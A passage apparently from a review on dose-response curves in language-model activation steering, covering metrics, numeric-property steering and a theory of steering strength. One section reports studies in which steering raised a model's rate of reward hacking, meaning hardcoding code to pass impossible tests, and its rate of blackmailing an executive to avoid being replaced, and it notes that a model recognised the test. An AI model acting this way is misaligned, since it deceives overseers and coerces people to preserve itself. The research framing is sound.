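| Series | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Slope | Rank correlation | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
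| Saturating | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Reversing | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

For the straight series, the products αm are 4.5, 2, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 2 and 4.5. They add up to 14, so the slope is 14/7 = 2.00. The saturating series has a total of 10 and a slope of 1.43. In the reversing series, the last two products are 0 and −1.5, so the total is 6 and the slope is still positive, at 0.86.

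A positive slope does not show that a curve is monotonic. In the reversing series, the response at the largest positive coefficient is −1, the same as at α = −0.5. The overall slope is positive because subtracting the vector lowers the response as intended. Over the four coefficients from 0 to 1.5, the slope is −0.80.

The slope also depends on the range of coefficients. If the experimenter had tested only −0.5, 0 and 0.5, all three series would have a slope of 2. Tan and colleagues recomputed steerability over different ranges and found the same overall trends. This supports their comparisons between datasets, but it does not test whether individual curves bend. They also fit lines to individual inputs and call an input anti-steerable if its slope is negative, meaning that steering moves the response opposite to the intended direction.

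Spearman's rank correlation, which Hong used for reading curves, can also summarise a steering curve. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where n is the number of doses and d_i is the difference between the rank of dose i and the rank of its response. When responses tie, each gets the average of the ranks they share, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Values just below 1 are ambiguous. The saturating series gets 0.96 because its last three values are tied, although it never falls. A series that rose up to α = 1 and then dipped slightly at 1.5 would also get 0.96.

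The area under the curve adds up the response over a range of doses. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines:

$$A = \sum_i \frac{m_i + m_{i+1}}{2}\,(\alpha_{i+1} - \alpha_i)$$

The areas in the table cover coefficients from 0 to 1.5. Over the whole range, including negative coefficients, the straight series would have an area of 0 because its two halves would cancel. The reversing series has a positive area in the table, so a positive area does not show that the response is monotonic.

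Pinto argues that measures of this kind fail to separate potency, which is about how much dose an effect requires, from efficacy, which is about how large the effect can get. Pharmacologists separate them by fitting a four-parameter logistic curve. *Saxitoxin-Equivalent Toxicity of Gymnodinium catenatum and Toxicity Equivalence Factors of GC Toxins*, a study of algal toxins, uses a form equivalent to

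$$y(\alpha) = B + \frac{T - B}{1 + (\mathrm{EC}_{50}/\alpha)^h}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Here y is the response, B is the bottom of the curve, T is the top, and h sets the steepness. The EC50 is the dose at which the response is halfway between B and T. If a judge's fear scores follow a curve with B = 1, T = 9, EC50 = 2 and h = 2, the scores are 2.6 at α = 1, 5 at α = 2, 7.4 at α = 4 and 8.5 at α = 8.

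This summary can distinguish curves that look alike at low doses. With B = 0 and h = 1, a curve with a top of 10 and a midpoint of 5 has the same initial slope as one with a top of 4 and a midpoint of 2. The first is less potent but can have a much larger effect at high doses. The midpoint is also useful for comparing a vector across settings, such as chat and agent tasks in Pinto. However, it has the same unit as the dose, so raw midpoints from different models are not comparable.

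The formula also cannot fit a response that rises and then falls, because its curve moves in only one direction, towards a plateau. When Pinto steered the model OLMo-2-7B towards refusal in agent tasks, the response rose to 0.995 at dose 30 and fell to about 0 at dose 43, where nearly all the output was incoherent. The software fitted a falling curve with a midpoint of 37.1, a dose Pinto had never tested. Pinto excluded this result from the main claims. Even among the more orderly results, the logistic formula fitted better than the alternatives in only one of five cases.

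### How many doses a fit needs

A curve with four adjustable parameters can often pass through four points exactly, so a good fit to four doses is weak evidence that the formula is right. A fifth dose can show that the formula doesn't fit. Pinto requires at least five doses that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint. Tan and colleagues use a grid with only three positive coefficients, which span a threefold range, enough to fit a slope but not a midpoint. In data from an earlier project, Pinto found 25 cases with doses for both chat and agent tasks, and only one met Pinto's requirement in both.

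A fit can fail if the doses are at the wrong values, even when there are enough of them. In one case, Pinto steered Llama-3.1-8B away from refusal in chat at doses of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 32. The response was 0.72 at dose 4 and 0 at all the others. The five doses span an eightfold range, but the midpoint could be almost anywhere between 4 and 8.

Some laboratory studies set rules for when a fitted midpoint can be reported. *Comparison of baricitinib, upadacitinib, and tofacitinib mediated regulation of cytokine signaling*, a study of three arthritis drugs, uses seven concentrations per curve. It accepts a midpoint only if the standard error is small enough and the measured response covers more than half of the range between the fitted top and bottom. *Structure-Affinity Correlations and Separable Optical Activity in Carbon Nanotube Protein Coronas* reports a numerical midpoint only when it lies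 within the tested range, and otherwise reports a lower bound. Similarly, researchers should report at most a lower bound if a steering curve is still climbing steeply at its largest coefficient.

### Choosing the coefficient on separate data

Many papers report the effect at one coefficient, often the one that worked best. This tends to overstate the effect, because the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck. Suppose a vector has no effect, and a researcher measures the share of outputs with the trait at eight coefficients, each with an independent standard error of 3.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the eight will exceed the true share by about 5 points. The bias is smaller in practice because researchers use the same prompts at every coefficient, so the errors are correlated. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the coefficient on one set of prompts and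 measuring its effect on another.

Raj does this for seven behaviours in four models. For each behaviour, Raj picks a layer using validation questions, then chooses among nine coefficients from −2 to 2, limiting how much accuracy the model may lose on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The layer and coefficient then stay fixed for the final test, even if they fail it. Behavioural gains on the validation and final questions had a rank correlation of 0.945. The order of the gains mostly carried over, but their size may not have, since halving every final gain would leave the correlation unchanged.

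The limits on lost accuracy were less reliable. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings passed both the behaviour test and the accuracy test on new data, compared with 72.7% with a limit of 3 points. Some settings probably failed because the test was strict, requiring the whole 95% confidence interval for lost accuracy to stay within the limit.

Even a study that splits its data can test a coefficient on some of the questions used to choose it. Kelkar and colleagues chose coefficients on a random half of their questions and tested them on the other half. They repeated the split several times and kept the coefficient that did best in the most splits, so between 18 and 22 of the 150 test questions in each run had also helped to choose it. They disclose this overlap but have not measured its effect, which is probably small because they chose from only eight nonzero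 coefficients for each vector.

Fixing the coefficient in advance keeps researchers from picking one that happens to give good results, but the fixed dose may be a bad one. Wu and colleagues first steered the five Qwen3 models at two-thirds of their depth, using a steering vector as long as the activation. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of concepts that passed their tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which could be mistaken for a decline with size. When they chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The two sets of results come from different procedures, so the difference between them does not exactly measure the effect of the better dose.

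## Does adding more of a direction change the output by degrees?

Most published steering curves rise with the dose, but many rise in jumps, and many show a behaviour becoming more frequent rather than stronger. Birth years are a good first example because the model's answer, such as 1929 or 1957, is already a number and doesn't need a judge to grade it.

### Steering a birth year

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) contains an early formal statement of the monotonic claim. Heinzerling and Inui worked mainly with Llama 2 13B and with properties such as birth year, elevation, population and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked the model for the value. They recorded the model's answer and its activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way up the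 layers.

To find a direction, they used partial least squares, a regression method that looks for directions along which activations vary together with the answers. In its plain form, the first direction is

$$w \propto \sum_e (y_e - \bar y)(x_e - \bar x)$$

where x_e is the activation for person e, y_e is the model's answer, and the bars stand for averages. Suppose the model answers 1880, 1900 and 1920 for three people with activations (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 5). The average year is 1900, so the sum is −20 × (1, 2) + 0 × (2, 2) + 20 × (3, 5) = (40, 60). If the answers had only two possible values, the same formula would give the difference of means. The method then sets aside what this direction accounts for and looks for another in the remainder, which produces a ranked series of directions called components. Because y is the model's own answer and not the true year, the components follow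 what the model will write, mistakes included.

Heinzerling and Inui call a representation monotonic if activations lie along a single vector u in the order of their quantities. For three people with birth years q_h > q_i > q_j, this means

$$x_h - x_j = \alpha_{hj}\,u, \qquad x_i - x_j = \alpha_{ij}\,u, \qquad \alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij} > 0$$

The definition requires the correct order along u but allows unequal spacing. For example, people born in 1850, 1900 and 1950 could lie at 0, 3 and 4.

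Real activations cannot satisfy the definition exactly, because people differ in other ways besides birth year, such as occupation. The definition also concerns where activations lie, which a reading curve measures. Heinzerling and Inui therefore tested it indirectly, by adding larger and larger multiples of u to one person's activation and checking whether the model's answers came out in order.

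They tested 80 values of α for each component, across the range of the 1,000 training examples along that component. For each property, they used 100 other people or places and computed the Spearman correlation between α and the number in the answer. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name. They chose this setting because it gave the best results on birth years in the smaller Llama 2 7B, so birth year may have a slight advantage over the other properties.

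### Karl Popper, born in 2012

The unsteered model correctly answers that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. The table shows some of its answers under steering, with α rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The correlations in the last row cover all 21 doses in the published table, which includes more doses than this one.

| α | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 4 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
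| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1858 | 1880 |
| −0.7 | 1619 | 1902 | 1887 | 1880 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1887 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1902 | 1902 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1902 | 1934 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1958 | 1957 |
| 0.6 | 1932 | 1955 | 1958 | 1968 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 1955 | 1984 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 1980 | 2012 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

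As more of component 5 is added, the model's answer for Popper's birth year rises to 1929, then 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012, which is 18 years after his death. A larger dose never gives an earlier year, and the correlation is below 1 only because neighbouring doses often give the same answer. The largest addition moves the birth year forward by 110 years, but the largest subtraction moves it back by only 22.

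Across the six components that Heinzerling and Inui show for Popper, the correlation ranges from 0.39 to 0.98. Component 1 is the most strongly related to birth year in the activations, but its effect is not the most monotonic. Subtracting it moves the answer back to 1619, but at α = −0.8 the answer jumps forward to 1888.

Checking whether a curve is monotonic requires looking for falls directly, because the Spearman correlation can rank a curve that reverses above one that never does. Component 1 reverses by 269 years and has a correlation of 0.91, while component 2 never reverses and has a correlation of 0.87. Component 2's answer stays at 1902 for 13 of the 21 doses, and these ties lower its correlation. The correlation also barely separates component 5 from component 4, whose answer falls from 1984 to 1980 at the last step.

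### A town of 7.5 billion people

The model gives the population of Zittau, a town in eastern Germany, as 40,000. Adding the top population component raises the answer to 10 million at α = 0.1, 1.3 billion at 0.2 and 7.5 billion at 0.5, where it stays. Subtracting the component lowers it to 12,000 at most. The correlation is 0.98, the same as for Popper's best component.

This response is monotonic but far from linear, even on a logarithmic scale, which may suit populations better because they vary so widely. Equal steps in dose multiply the answer by 250, then by 130, then leave it unchanged for two steps, then multiply it by about 6. The answers also stop being plausible populations for a town. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the jumps and plateaus come partly from how the model splits numbers into tokens and partly from figures that were common in its training text. Two such figures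 may be the former populations of China, about 1.3 billion, and of the world, about 7.5 billion.

They also take the jumps as a sign that activation space is not linear in this direction. The jumps alone do not establish this, because a written answer can jump while the logits behind it change smoothly. Suppose each year were a single token, and the logits were 5 − 5α for 1902, a constant 4 for 1929, and 2 + 5α for 1957. None of these logits jumps as α increases, but a model that always writes the most likely answer would switch from 1902 to 1929 at α = 0.2 and from 1929 to 1957 at α = 0.4. Researchers would need to record the probabilities of several candidate answers at each dose to tell whether the computation jumps or only the written answer does.

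### Averages over many people and places

Popper and Zittau are single cases. Over the 100 test examples for each property, the mean correlation in Llama 2 13B was 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The highest value in the text is 0.90, for the year in which someone's working life began. As component 2 shows, a mean of 0.84 could occur without any reversals, if answers often stayed the same but otherwise moved in the right direction.

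Unlike the other properties, longitude wraps around, because −180° and 180° are the same line. A place at 179° that moves two degrees east ends up at −179°, so its longitude falls by 358°. A push that moves places steadily east could therefore produce a low rank correlation.

But the wrap-around is unlikely to explain most of the low score. Of the ten sample places that Heinzerling and Inui list for longitude, the closest to the line is the Korean Empire at about 127°, and eight are in Europe or the eastern half of the United States, so only a large push would carry them across. Heinzerling and Inui suggest instead that the model encodes longitude and population less well. The score could also be low because some answers leave out "west". Moving a place from 70° west to 60° west moves it east, which should raise its longitude, but without the "west" the number falls from 70 to 60.

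These means are also hard to reconcile with the same model's average effect of 0.85 ± 0.07 across all the properties. If 0.07 is the standard deviation, it is too small for a set that contains 0.55 and 0.65. The general finding is more reliable than the exact values, since the researchers draw similar conclusions from Llama 2 7B, Falcon 7B and Mistral 7B. The average effect was weaker in Llama 2 7B, at 0.65, and the edits also changed answers about properties that they did not target.

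All four models date from 2023. A later study, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, by El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues including Heinzerling and Inui, uses the same regression method. It tests whether models use these directions to compare two people, for example to decide whether Cristiano was born before Messi. This comparison has only two possible answers, so it can show that the model relies on the order of birth years, but not how far each extra dose shifts the birth year.

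### Cheating on impossible tasks

Most behaviours don't produce a number like a birth year, so researchers often run the model many times at each dose and count how often the behaviour occurs. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for reward hacking, which means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing the expected results directly into its code.

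In one task, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an unrealistically short time limit. In an unsteered run, it measured Python's built-in function at about 0.0005 seconds for 100,000 numbers, five times the limit, and reported that the requirement might be too strict. In a run steered with the "desperate" vector, the model identified that the test lists were evenly spaced sequences, which a formula can add up almost instantly. It wrote code that checked at most ten numbers before applying the formula, so the code would pass the tests but give wrong sums for many other lists.

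Across all seven tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the "desperate" vector was subtracted at a strength of 0.1 to about 70% when it was added at the same strength. With the "calm" vector, the rate fell from about 65% at −0.1 to about 10% at +0.1. Even the largest vector added or subtracted was only a tenth as long as a typical activation.

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the effect of "desperate" as a fourteen-fold increase, from 5% to 70%. The ratio is so large mainly because 5% is close to zero. In percentage points, the two vectors have similar effects, 65 for "desperate" and 55 for "calm".

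The tasks differ in how often the model cheats without steering, though most show the same trend. The list task is especially sensitive to steering. The model cheats in 30% of unsteered runs, in every run with "desperate" at +0.05, and in none at −0.05. "Calm" gives the same rates with the signs reversed. The cheating rate on this task thus moves between 0% and 100% over a dose change of 0.1, while the average over all seven tasks changes less over a dose change of 0.2.

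An average can rise gradually even if the model switches abruptly on every task. Suppose that on each of seven tasks the model never cheats below some strength and always cheats above it. If the seven switching points are evenly spaced, the average rises in seven steps of 14 percentage points, which would look like a smooth slope once error bars are added. The model's behavior on the list task is close to such a switch. Curves for single tasks therefore show better than the average whether the response is gradual, and Sofroniew and colleagues publish them.

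### Blackmail with the same two vectors

The same vectors also changed how often the model blackmailed someone in a fictional office. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that learns from company emails that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises too often that it is in a test and never blackmails Kyle.

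| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate", +0.05 | 72% |
| "Desperate", −0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm", +0.05 | 0% |
| "Calm", −0.05 | 66% |

Both vectors move the rate in the expected direction from the unsteered baseline. The table supports an ordered response, but three doses per vector are too few to show much about its shape. How precisely an observed rate of 0% estimates the true rate also depends on the number of runs. If none of 50 runs at a dose involved blackmail, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

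In a separate test without steering, the researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each one 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail tended to have higher activation along "desperate" and lower activation along "calm", even before the model started its reply. Activation along these directions therefore also tracks differences in blackmail that arise without steering, although there were only six prompts and they also differed in wording.

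A count of blackmail can fall while the model's behaviour gets worse. With the "calm" vector at −0.1, the model often stops threatening Kyle and instead tells the whole company about the affair. This doesn't count as blackmail, because Kyle gets no chance to prevent the disclosure, but the researchers consider it even more extreme. The "angry" vector can produce the same behaviour when added strongly. A graded scale could avoid this problem by giving no action, a private threat and public exposure separate scores.

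### A higher rate or a stronger response?

When each run either contains the behaviour or does not, a rising curve shows that the behaviour has become more likely, not that it has become more intense. Hill's smoking figures have the same form, since every doctor either died of lung cancer or did not. Toxicologists call a yes-or-no outcome like this a quantal response. They distinguish it from a graded response, such as a change in blood pressure, whose size they can measure in a single subject.

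If a fear direction encodes how afraid a character is, adding more of it should turn a nervous hiker into a terrified one. If it only raises the odds that a story is frightening, adding more should produce frightening stories more often without making them more intense. Both accounts predict that the rate of frightening stories will rise, so a rising rate can't show which is correct.

The reward-hacking curves are even less direct evidence about intensity, because they measure cheating, which is something a desperate programmer might do, rather than the concept the vector stands for. Sofroniew and colleagues found no visible sign of desperation in the cheating transcript they show for "desperate", where the reasoning reads as calm and methodical. When they subtracted "calm" instead, the model wrote in capitals, interrupted itself and asked whether it was supposed to "CHEAT". They observed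 that such markers generally increase with steering strength, which is evidence of graded intensity, but they report this as an impression from reading transcripts and give no scores.

Measuring the difference in log-probability between two answers, instead of recording which one the model chooses, gives a graded result for each input. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used this measure to check vectors for contrasts such as indoor and outdoor, large and small, and fast and slow. After an unsteered conversation, the researchers asked the model to describe its surroundings, their scale or their pace in one of two words. They steered the model only while it processed this question and the answers. Compared with no steering, doses of −1 and +1 moved the log-probability difference in the intended direction in most cases.

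This measure doesn't need repeated sampling, but it still measures probability. A model that is almost certain to answer "large" is not describing a larger place than one that is only slightly more likely to answer "large" than "small". A test of size would need a question about something like the room's width in metres, and would then resemble the test for birth years.

### Scoring the strength of each text

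Some recent studies score how strongly a text expresses an emotion. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings of emotional intensity and text quality from 190 people. The texts came from a variant of Llama-3-8B steered towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. The researchers computed the vectors as differences of means from Reddit comments and added them at every layer. Each person rated texts at different strengths, so someone who gives high scores to everything does not distort the comparison between strengths.

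Raters noticed the differences much more for some emotions than for others. The researchers summarise each effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that goes with steering strength after setting aside variation due to other factors in the analysis. It was 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, but only 0.042 for surprise. Partial eta squared does not depend on the order of the strengths, so it could be high even if ratings rose and then fell as strength increased. A strength of about 0.15 reliably increased the target emotions and kept the text comprehensible.

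Diallo and colleagues also scored the texts automatically, using the probability that an emotion classifier assigned to the target emotion. This again confuses probability with intensity. A classifier can assign fear a probability of 99% when a story's narrator is only a little nervous, as long as the nervousness is obvious, so the human ratings are better evidence of degree.

In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score emotion in answers to 80 scenarios for each of eight emotions. They compared coefficients of 0, 5, 10 and 50 on three models. The average score rises at every step:

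| Model | α = 0 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-70B | 71.3 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 85.7 |

Scores are high even without steering because the scenarios already call for the emotion. In 21 of the 24 combinations of model and emotion, the score rises with every increase in steering. If the scores were random, each combination would have about a 1 in 24 chance of doing this. One exception, a drop of 0.02 for fear on the smaller Qwen model, is surely noise. The other two are disgust on Llama, which rises from 51.3 to 61.6, falls to 54.2, then rises to 63.1, and trust on the largest model, which ends slightly below its unsteered score.

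The curves flatten at high doses. On Llama, the average score rises by about 1 point per unit of α between 0 and 5, but by less than 0.1 point per unit between 10 and 50. The flattening may be partly due to the scale, since scores for joy already exceed 90 at α = 10.

Two features of the method limit what these results show about a representation of emotion. First, Yong and colleagues add the vector at the last layer, where little computation remains except the conversion to logits. The vector therefore favours similar words at every token, and a larger dose favours them more. Second, their procedure, as written, subtracts each emotion's average shift, which a difference of means would keep, and builds the vector from the remaining variation between scenarios. It isn't obvious why this variation should represent the emotion.

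Even a rising average of intensity scores can come from a change in frequency. If texts without the emotion score 0, then

$$\bar I(\alpha) = p(\alpha)\,s(\alpha)$$

where p is the share of texts that express the emotion and s is their average score. Suppose 20% of stories are frightening without steering, and each of these scores 8. The average is 1.6. If steering makes 60% of stories frightening, still at 8 each, the average rises to 4.8. It would rise by the same amount if every story went from 1.6 to 4.8. Only the second case is a graded change in intensity. The two are easy to tell apart in a histogram of the scores at each dose, or by averaging only the texts that express the emotion. The same approach would work for blackmail if a judge graded how threatening each blackmail email was.

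Speech allows a finer measurement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) varied the strength of an emotion feature from −60 to +60. It kept the words and the speaker fixed, so the emotion could change only through the way the model spoke the words. The audio's average similarity to a prototype of the target emotion rose smoothly from about 0.77 to 0.86. But this similarity was calculated from another model's representation of the audio, and a rise of 0.09 may not be easy to hear.

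An intensity score for text means little without a coherence score. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters judged steered texts, and steering produced a large shift in emotional tone. Texts steered towards joy averaged 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, but texts steered towards anger averaged 2.43 and were full of profanity. A rater could fairly call such text very negative, but it does not show that the model can express anger by degrees.

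## What shape does theory predict?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give the most detailed theory of steering strength. They prove, for a simplified language model, that as the dose increases, a concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve, while most of its individual words become more likely and then less likely again. Real transformers differ most from this model at high doses, where the geometry of activations is another reason for curves to level off.

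### A model simple enough to solve

In the simplified model, every token in the vocabulary belongs to exactly one concept. The paper's running example has nine tokens: three lowercase letters, three capitals and three Greek letters. Each context, meaning the text so far, contains tokens from a single concept. A token's probability depends only on whether the context comes from the same concept as the token, and is higher when it does.

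The model has one activation h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits, with no layers in between. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. They steer with the difference between the mean activation of q contexts from the target concept (the set P) and the mean activation of q contexts from outside it (the set N).

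The steered logits are W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, so each logit changes at a constant rate as α increases. The rate is the token's average logit after the contexts in P minus its average logit after those in N. In a perfectly trained model, logits are log-probabilities plus a constant for each context, and softmax ignores such constants. The rate is therefore effectively

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P}\log p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N}\log p(z \mid c_i)$$

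where p(z | c_i) is the probability of token z after context c_i. The paper calls M(z) the log-odds of z. If M is 2, the token is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely after a typical target context as after a typical other one. Under the model's assumptions, M is positive for every target token and zero or negative for all the rest. With p₀ as the unsteered probability, the steered probability is

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

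Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator of this fraction. The difference between their logits therefore changes linearly with α, by α times the difference between their values of M. This supports the view of Tan and colleagues that logit differences should be closer to linear than probabilities. Any bend in a logit-difference curve must come from something the simplified model leaves out.

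### Why a word can peak while its concept keeps rising

Suppose there are only three tokens. A and B are fear words, perhaps "terrified" and "worried", and C stands for everything else. A is rare but very specific to fear, with p₀ = 0.01 and M = 2. B has p₀ = 0.09 and M = 1, and C has p₀ = 0.90 and M = 0. The formula gives these probabilities:

| α | A | B | C | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
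| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

(Rounding explains why the last column sometimes differs by 0.01 from the sum of the first two.)

B always gains on C and always loses ground to A. At low doses C has most of the probability, so B rises at C's expense. At high doses A has most of it, and B falls. In general, the slope of a token's probability is

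$$\frac{dp_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\bigl(M(z) - \bar M_\alpha\bigr)$$

where M̄_α is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its own M is above this average. The average itself keeps rising, because its slope is the variance of M, which cannot be negative. In the example it starts at 0.11 and passes B's value of 1 at α = 2.25, which is where B peaks.

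As α increases, only the tokens with the highest M in the vocabulary keep becoming more probable, and only those with the lowest M keep becoming less probable. The probability of every other token has a single peak, which comes at a lower α for off-target tokens than for target tokens. The position of the peak also depends on the prompt. If the text is already frightening, so that A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, B peaks at α = 0.80 instead.

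The total for the two fear words cannot peak. Its odds are

$$\frac{p_\alpha(A) + p_\alpha(B)}{p_\alpha(C)} = \frac{0.01\,e^{2\alpha} + 0.09\,e^{\alpha}}{0.90}$$

Both terms on top grow with α, so the odds can only rise. The argument works for any vocabulary in the simplified model, because every target term grows and no off-target term does. If all target tokens had the same log-odds m and all other tokens had 0, the odds would grow by a factor of e^{mα}, and the total S would be

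$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r + m\alpha)}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\left(\frac{r + m\alpha}{2}\right)\right]$$

where r is the logarithm of the odds at α = 0. This is the logistic curve, with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) giving its S shape. When log-odds differ between tokens, a function ν(α) replaces mα. Its slope is the average M of the target tokens minus the average M of the others. In the example, this slope rises from 1.10 at α = 0 to 1.86 at α = 4, so the curve is somewhat steeper on the right than a true logistic.

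The tanh formula alone barely constrains the curve's shape, since any rising curve between 0 and 1 fits it if ν can be anything. The limits on ν constrain it more. The slope of ν is always positive and never exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest M, so the concept's probability cannot fall or jump.

An off-target concept may rise at first. If it contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest log-odds, though, its probability goes to zero at both extremes. (The paper's text describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered value, but the limit in the theorem is zero.)

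### The cost of a small dose and the end point of a large one

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting text. Cross-entropy measures this as the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, so higher values are worse. For small α, it rises by approximately

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where π_j is the frequency of context j and Var_j(M) is the variance of M over the unsteered next-token probabilities in that context. In the three-token example the variance is 0.118. Cross-entropy rises by 0.0006 at α = 0.1 and by 0.0025 at α = 0.2, so doubling the dose roughly quadruples the cost. By α = 1 the true rise is 0.088, while the formula, which holds only near zero, gives 0.059.

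The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of cross-entropy, where the curve is flat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. But a real model is not exactly at its minimum, so a small push in one direction could in principle help a little. Steering can also help on selected text, as the "weddings" vector did on sentences about weddings.

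At large doses, the simplified model gives all the probability to the tokens with the highest M. A transformer behaves differently because it normalises activations, rescaling them to a standard size before each block of computation and again before the logits. For example, suppose two texts have activations (4, 3) and (8, 0), which point in quite different directions. Adding the steering vector (3, 4) at α = 100 changes them to (304, 403) and (308, 400). Scaled to length 1, these are (0.60, 0.80) and (0.61, 0.79), both almost identical to the direction of the steering vector. Later layers cannot restore the lost difference, because each receives a normalised input and can add only a limited amount, while αv grows without limit.

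For steering at every token of the prompt, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits approach those the vector would produce alone:

$$y(\alpha) \to \mathrm{LN}(v)\,W^\top \quad \text{as } \alpha \to +\infty$$

Here y is the list of logits and LN is the normalisation step. In this limit the prompt no longer affects the output, so every steering curve based on next-token probabilities must eventually level off. The curve can level off below 100%, because the limiting distribution may give the concept's words any share of the probability. If the curve rises above that share first, it must come back down. The proof that a concept's total probability never falls applies only to the simplified model.

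### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked for these shapes in 11 models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. They tested 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and math. Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing each concept. The comparison set was either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 texts that the model to be steered generated from an empty prompt.

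To test single tokens, the researchers plotted a few of the most likely next tokens at α = 200, the largest dose. Most of these tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. But this selection leaves out tokens that peaked early and then vanished, so the plots don't show how common each shape is across the vocabulary. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M will dominate. This was true when the researchers steered the last layer but generally not when they steered intermediate layers, which is the more common choice.

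For whole concepts, they generated 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether the concept was present. The lenient instructions accepted any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. This suits a theory about token probabilities, but a string of unconnected cruel words would count as success for "evil". They show mostly S-shaped curves in the main text, and in the appendix they call the prediction "more often true than false" over a wider set of layers and concepts.

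Steering early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and "lying" gave messier curves than "joy". In some settings the most likely next token became a dash or a full stop over a range of doses, and the output degenerated. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly scored as evil. A stricter judge prompt with examples removed most of this early rise, although the researchers wrote it after seeing the dip.

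Replacing the judge with either of two other instruction-tuned models produced similar S-shaped curves, but a small model without instruction tuning was an unreliable judge. Cross-entropy gave cleaner results. On a million tokens of web text, it was U-shaped around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large doses.

### Which assumptions fail

Real texts mix concepts, and a word such as "cold" can belong to several. Some concepts have almost no words of their own. For example, the most likely tokens under sycophancy steering included "you" and "absolutely", which are common in all kinds of text. The theory also covers only the next token, but a story or a refusal runs to hundreds of tokens, and each one changes the context for those that follow.

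The curve's shape depends most on the assumption that M is positive for the concept's tokens and no others. If token A were a swear word that often accompanies fear without expressing it, the fear curve would be B's alone, which rises to 0.32 and falls back to 0.14. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the assumption seems to hold in practice, but it could fail for a direction that also picks up something associated with the concept. That failure may be one cause of the measured peaks in trait expression.

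### Saturation as a limit on turning

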